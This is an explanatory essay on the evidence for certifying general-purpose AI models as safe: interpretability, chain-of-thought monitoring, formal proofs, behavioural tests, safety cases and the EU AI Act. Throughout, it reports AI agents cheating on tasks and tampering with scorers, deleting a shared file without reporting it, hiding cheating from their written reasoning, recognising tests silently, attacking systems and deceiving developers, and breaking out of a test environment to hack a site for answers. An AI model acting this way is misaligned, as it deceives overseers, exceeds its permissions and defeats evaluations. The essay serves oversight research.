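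Amodei bet strongly that interpretability would reliably diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting "most model problems" by 2027. But Amodei also worried that AI might advance too fast for interpretability to be ready in time, and opposed mandating its use yet because it was unclear what a law should require companies to do. So even a leading supporter did not think certifiers could use the method yet.

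Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to think interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda argues that its supporters hold behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability tools can't meet either. The tools make errors, and nobody knows how to show that a model contains no deceptive mechanism. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts. If researchers understood 99.9% of them, a million would remain, and a dangerous one could be among them.

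One commenter on Nanda's post suggested running only the part of the model that people understand, but another replied that existing explanations account for perhaps 20% to 50% of the tiny parts of models they try to explain.

Nanda still wants interpretability as one safeguard among several, since it may catch things that other methods miss. In *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda recommended probes, calling them "really simple, really boring". A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal numbers. In the toy network, h1 is above 0 exactly when the first sensor reads higher than the second, so a probe on h1 would reveal that comparison even when the network raises an alert either way. Nanda also said in the interview that neither interpretability nor anything else was going to provide a guarantee that a model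 isn't deceptive.

In December 2025, Nanda's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and would work on specific safety problems, measuring whether its methods helped. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises tests. The most effective method in that work was steering, a simple technique that adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal numbers to strengthen or weaken a concept.

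Anthropic has since used a more elaborate tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool, which is a pair of language models. The first turns a set of internal numbers into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. The descriptions revealed cases where Claude had recognised that it was in a test but didn't say so.

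Durán and Jongsma's objection to using one opaque program to explain another applies here, though less strongly than usual. If the description leaves out something important, the second model should rebuild the numbers badly, and auditors can measure the error. But the training doesn't reward descriptions for being true, so a description could contain false details and still score well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their main findings with other methods.

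In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its focus, from fully understanding how networks work to research that could help safety work within about 18 months. One reason is the need to find out why Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Internal evidence suits this kind of investigation well because the investigator knows which event to examine, whereas a certifier has to rule out events that haven't happened.

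### What models write about their own reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An inspector can read these steps without special tools, which makes them the easiest explanation to obtain. They are useful as evidence only if they include the factors that determined the answer.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note saying which answer a professor favoured or a file that appeared to contain the answer key. When the hint caused a model to switch to the suggested answer, they checked whether it appeared in the written reasoning. It did 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1, and both rates were lower on harder questions. In a second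 experiment, the researchers trained models in environments with a loophole that earned full marks for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the loophole almost every time, but in five of the six environments it appeared in their reasoning in fewer than 2% of cases.

A monitor that only looked for mentions of the hint would have missed about three-quarters of these cases with Claude. However, a model can follow a hint without working anything out. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave models harmful tasks too difficult to do without written steps. The models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor unless the researchers gave them a lot of help. In late 2025, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI compared models across 24 environments and found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Written reasoning may therefore be better evidence about a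 complicated plan than about a simple bias.

That advantage shrinks as models learn to reason more without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without verbalising its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A commenter on Nanda's 2025 post had predicted roughly this, arguing that the models most in need of control might reason in ways nobody could read.

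Training can also make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. An assessor who sees no sign of cheating in a model's reasoning therefore needs to know whether the developer ever trained the model to reason that way, and usually only the developer can say.

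### Guaranteed Safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a much more ambitious use of proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their framework has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to checking, that the system meets the specification according to the world model

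In the drone example, the world model contains the equations of motion and the strongest wind, and the specification is that the drone must not cross the boundary. The verifier must prove that no allowed wind can carry the drone across. The competition's queries about small controllers already work this way. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend the method to far more capable systems, and would accept a proved limit on the probability of harm where certainty is impossible.

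A proof of this kind is only as good as the world model. If the proof limits the chance of harm to p when the world model is right, and the chance that the world model is wrong in some way that matters is q, then

chance of harm ≤ p + q

With p at one in a billion and q at 1%, the limit is about 1%. Improving the proof further wouldn't help.

Andrew Dickson's main objections in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) amount to saying that q will stay large. Proofs apply to symbols, and the physical world matches those symbols only approximately. The dangers that worry people most, such as an engineered virus, involve biology that nobody can fully simulate and starting conditions that nobody can measure precisely. Dickson also points out that anyone can recheck a proof about a program on their own computer, but relying on a proof about a machine requires someone to inspect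 the machine repeatedly to confirm that it still matches the description.

A defender of formal guarantees can answer that engineers have always relied on approximate models with safety margins. Dalrymple and colleagues would also monitor the system in operation and switch to a safe mode when the world stops behaving as the model predicts, as VeriPhy's monitors do for a ground robot. This answer is convincing for drones and power grids. But a chatbot that gives medical advice would need a world model of how patients react to what it tells them, and Dickson's objection seems decisive in that case for now.

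The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this approach through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed. The original plan was for a capable AI system to help experts write a world model and specification for one application, such as balancing an electricity grid, and then produce a controller with a proof. In late 2025, ARIA dropped its plan to fund a new organisation to develop specialised AI for this, because general models were improving so quickly, and chose to concentrate on the mathematical tools instead. The programme therefore tests whether proofs can cover particular systems that AI helps to build, rather than trying to certify a general-purpose model.

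### Proving the output instead of the model

A developer can often prove properties of a language model's output instead of the model itself. If a model writes a sorting program and a proof that the program works, a small checker can confirm the proof. A confirmed proof holds regardless of the model's size, training data or honesty.

This route has become much more practical. In 2025, Zhe Ye and colleagues introduced VERINA, a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. With one try per task, the best model wrote correct code for 61.4% of them, a sound and complete specification for 51.0%, and a successful proof for only 3.6%. Proof was clearly the bottleneck, but AI systems now write machine-checked proofs of hard research theorems. A shortage of people who can write proofs is therefore a much weaker reason to leave software unverified.

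Specifications haven't become easier to check in the same way. No program can reject every wrong specification as a proof checker rejects every wrong proof, because whether a specification is right depends on what people want. Suppose the specification for the sorting program requires only that each number in the output be at least as large as the one before. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, so the specification must also require the output to contain exactly the same numbers as the input. Someone has to notice that omission, and even experts like the ACAS Xu researchers wrote one property that they didn't really want.

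The seL4 operating-system kernel gives an idea of how much people would still have to read if AI wrote the proofs. When Gerwin Klein and colleagues presented its verification in 2009, the kernel had about 8,700 lines of C code, its abstract specification about 4,900 lines, and the proof about 200,000. The proof took around 20 person-years. AI could do most of that work, but someone would still have to decide whether the 4,900 lines describe a secure kernel. A second model could help by looking for unintended programs that satisfy a specification, such as the one that returns an empty list.

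For software with clear requirements, specification is probably the main bottleneck now. Proofs about the language model itself face further obstacles. Large models are far too big for the exact verifiers described earlier, and a proof must still cover every case, however quickly it is written. Some of the obvious properties to prove are also false. A language model normally gives every possible next word a probability above zero, so unless its software cuts off unlikely words, it has some chance of producing any text. No one can prove that such a model will never write instructions for a nerve agent. A proof could at most bound the probability that it does, or apply to a filter placed after the model.

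### When understanding shortens a proof

Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues combined interpretability with proof in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They reasoned that people who really understand how a network works should be able to prove something about its accuracy without checking every input.

For example, suppose each sensor in the toy network reports only in steps of 0.001. The square where x1 lies between 0.4 and 0.8 and x2 between 0.2 and 0.6 then contains 401 × 401 = 160,801 inputs. Running the network on all of them proves that the alert always sounds in that square. But an engineer who has worked out that the score is 2·x1 − 0.7 when x1 ≥ x2, and x1 + x2 − 0.7 otherwise, can prove the same thing in two lines.

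Gross and colleagues proved bounds on the accuracy of 151 tiny transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each had learned to pick the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The team wrote 102 proof strategies that used different amounts of knowledge about how the networks worked. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network, and for proofs of similar length, more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

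This gives a certifier a score for how good an explanation is, which the tests of saliency maps could not. Wilson Wu and colleagues scored explanations this way for networks that had learned to combine the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Their own explanation led to a proof that ran three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Earlier published explanations of the same kind of network gave them no useful guarantee, so those explanations had evidently missed something important.

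Compact proofs are hard to scale because they must allow for the worst case in every part of a network that nobody can explain. Suppose an explanation covers 100 components, each with an unexplained remainder of up to 0.01. If the remainders were random, they would mostly cancel and add up to about 0.1. The proof must allow for a total of 1, which could easily exceed the margin by which the network gets the answer right. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up of unstructured error as a main obstacle to applying the method to larger models. A language model has vastly more components and, on Nanda's account, explanations leave much more of it unexplained. Compact proofs are probably the best available definition of understanding a model well enough to certify it, and nobody is close to meeting that standard.

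### What behavioural tests can bound

Most evidence about general-purpose models comes from running them on tasks and counting what goes wrong. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. One test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

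| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The rates for the Anthropic models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), which also reports that most public safety data come from developers. Gray Swan is an outside tester and keeps its test items private, so developers can't easily train models to pass them.

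The differences are large enough to matter to a company choosing between models, but the figures are much weaker as upper limits on how often an agent will cheat once deployed. Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. A model could score 0.8% by cheating rarely in every scenario, or by cheating in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, a customer whose work resembled that one scenario would see a rate of 20%.

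By repeating the tests, a tester learns more about the same 25 scenarios but nothing about a 26th. Suppose a model never cheated in any of them, and they were a random sample of the kinds of situation agents face. The tester could say with 95% confidence only that the model cheats in fewer than about 11% of those kinds of situation. Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios rather than sampling them at random, so even that bound doesn't strictly apply. The rate in ordinary work could be much lower, since most tasks give an agent less reason to cheat, or it could be higher if an agent finds a loophole that nobody had thought of.

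Misuse is even harder to bound, because attackers choose their inputs and can try again. Gray Swan estimates that a single attempt has a 1.4% chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons. If attempts were independent, a series of 50 would include at least one success about half the time. Levy and Perl cite work in which minor changes to the format of harmful requests made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time.

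Tests can still stop a release. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it had done worse than the previous model in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the scope users had authorised and whether it honestly reported what it had done.

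A comparison like this depends less on realistic tests than a failure rate does, because unrealistic scenarios are unrealistic for both models and the worse score is still informative. But the result depends on the baseline. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes a report, published the same week, from the UK's AI Security Institute on GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI had already released. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, including creating fake identities to deceive software developers, so a successor that merely matched it would not be reassuring.

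Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but shouldn't have been the one to make it, since the company loses money by holding a model back and its competitors may be less careful. There is also a statistical reason not to leave the decision to the developer. A developer that retrains a model until it passes the developer's own tests will sometimes succeed by luck, as the maker of the X-ray classifier could with repeated updates. OpenAI said it would keep working on the same base model, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Gray Swan's low rate for GPT-6.2 Astra is useful because it comes from tests that OpenAI did not design.

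### Models that recognise a test

The usual calculations assume that a system behaves the same way in tests and in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars violated that assumption because engineers had programmed them to detect emissions tests and run cleaner during them. A language model can learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it.

Suppose a developer runs 2,995 tests, sees no failures, and claims a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If the model recognised 90% of the tests and behaved well in those because it recognised them, only about 300 tests were informative, enough to support a claim of about 1 in 100. If it recognised all of them, the results place no limit on how often it fails when it doesn't recognise a test, and running more of the same tests won't change that.

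More generally, if a model misbehaves at rate r when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does, then

measured rate = (1 − a) · r

where a is the share of tests it recognises. A tester who knew a could correct for it, provided a was below 1. Asking the model isn't a dependable way to find out. When the AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked, as Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports. Reading the chain of thought gives only a lower limit on a, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found recognition that Claude never wrote down.

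Interpretability may be most useful to a certifier for checking whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Auditors can estimate how often the model recognises a test, or steer it to weaken that recognition and see whether its behaviour gets worse. Anthropic did the second with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Steering may disturb other parts of the model, which makes the results uncertain. But these methods let auditors check the assumption behind a failure count, that the model behaves the same way outside tests, which they can't check by counting failures alone.

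A bad test result isn't always harmless just because the model recognized the test. GPT-6 Astra often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, so its attacks might have been a kind of play. Robert Kirk of the AI Security Institute replied, in a comment that Jackson quotes, that the model's reasoning was uncertain and that it also attacked "targets it stated were real". In July 2026, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

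Testers can also replay tasks from real use, which makes it harder for a model to recognize that it is being tested. The model then sees much the same inputs as in service, and any remaining difference must come from the setting, such as simulated tools.

### Safety cases for models without a task

Since no single kind of evidence is enough, several developers and researchers have turned to safety cases. A safety case lets the developer combine tests, expert judgement and proofs, as long as the developer explains how they support the conclusion.

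In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain why traditional safety cases don't transfer easily to AI. An aircraft's safety case starts from a specification and a list of known ways to fail. The makers of a language model discover many of its abilities after training, and may change it after other companies have built products on it. Often there is also no right answer to test against, so the developer argues that the system is no worse than the method it replaces. That comparison can be weak, because nobody may have certified the old method. Lee and colleagues offer templates for such arguments and try them on an AI system that evaluates government tenders, which has a more defined use than a general-purpose model.

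For the model itself, the simplest safety argument is that it can't do the harm in question. If tests show that a model can't help a novice make a biological weapon, nobody needs to know whether it would help if it could. Joshua Clymer and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that this argument stops working as models improve. Developers then have to argue that their controls would contain a dangerous model or, failing that, that the model is trustworthy. Trustworthiness is much harder to support, because it depends on how the model behaves when it could do harm without being caught.

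Anthropic's risk reports are the most developed examples. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". The company's August 2026 report raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the August report runs to 186 pages and also covers automated research and chemical and biological weapons, but sets out a formal model only for misalignment. The "low" rating is a judgement, so outsiders can disagree with it but can't recalculate it as they could a confidence interval.

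Outside reviewers also differ in how much they can check. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw an unredacted version and other material for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6. For the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could veto publication of the review or redact any part of it, a power that an aircraft maker doesn't have over EASA's findings. Anthropic made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues didn't change their conclusions. They expect future reviews to have different terms.

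### What EU law accepts

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document how they built and tested a model and to give the companies that build on it enough information to understand its abilities and limits. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

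The EU AI Act requires neither a proof nor an explanation of a model's outputs. A provider can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, while Meta refused.

The Code's safety and security chapter covers four risks in particular: loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Before releasing a model, the provider must decide what level of each risk it will accept, evaluate the model, and send the Commission a report that justifies the release. The report must include the safety margins and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, so the Code comes close to requiring a safety case.

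Almost all the evidence the chapter suggests is behavioural, such as question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming (in which testers act as attackers), simulations, and studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous. The chapter lists more transparent chains of thought and techniques that give "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" among the possible safeguards, but a provider can comply without using either. It also tells providers to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for example by deliberately underperforming, but does not say how anyone would know they had succeeded.

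Providers choose the acceptable level of risk themselves, as under Article 9. They must normally involve outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Flexible rules make sense while methods change every few months, but they leave the Commission to judge a provider's justification without a fixed number to compare it with.

If a company builds a high-risk product on a general-purpose model, a notified body may have to assess the product. The July 2026 amendment introduced codes for the kinds of AI a notified body is competent to assess, including generative and agentic systems. A manufacturer can therefore find a body with the right expertise, but the codes don't specify what evidence would be enough for certification.

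### Scoring the approaches

The table compares the kinds of evidence for a large general-purpose model by how much someone has to specify first, how the resources required change as models grow, and how much an outsider has to trust the developer.

| Evidence | Specification needed | Cost as models grow | Trust in the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reasoning | Little | Low, but stronger models may write down less | High, since training can hide the reasons |
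| Interpretability | Little | High, with incomplete coverage | High, unless the assessor can use the model's internals |
| Proof about the model | Complete for each property | Prohibitive at present | Low, if the assessor can check the proof |
| Proof about its output | Complete for each program | Hardly changes | Very low |
| Behavioural tests | A way to grade each result | Rises with the range of tasks | Moderate, or lower with private outside tests |
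| Runtime limits on actions | One rule for each action | Hardly changes | Low, if the user's own software enforces them |

Proofs about outputs and limits on actions scale best because neither depends on what happens inside the model. A bank can cap the payments an agent makes, and an engineer can require a proof with every program a model writes, regardless of the model's size or who trained it. But these methods cover only work that someone can specify precisely, which excludes much of what people ask language models to do, such as summarising a patient's notes.

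Behavioural tests cover far more of what general-purpose models do, and much of their weakness comes from situations that testers haven't sampled and from models that detect when they are being tested. Outside testers can reduce the first problem by using more varied private scenarios. Addressing the second requires access to the model's internals, which its maker can refuse, so a regulator that wants to rely on test results would also have to secure that access.
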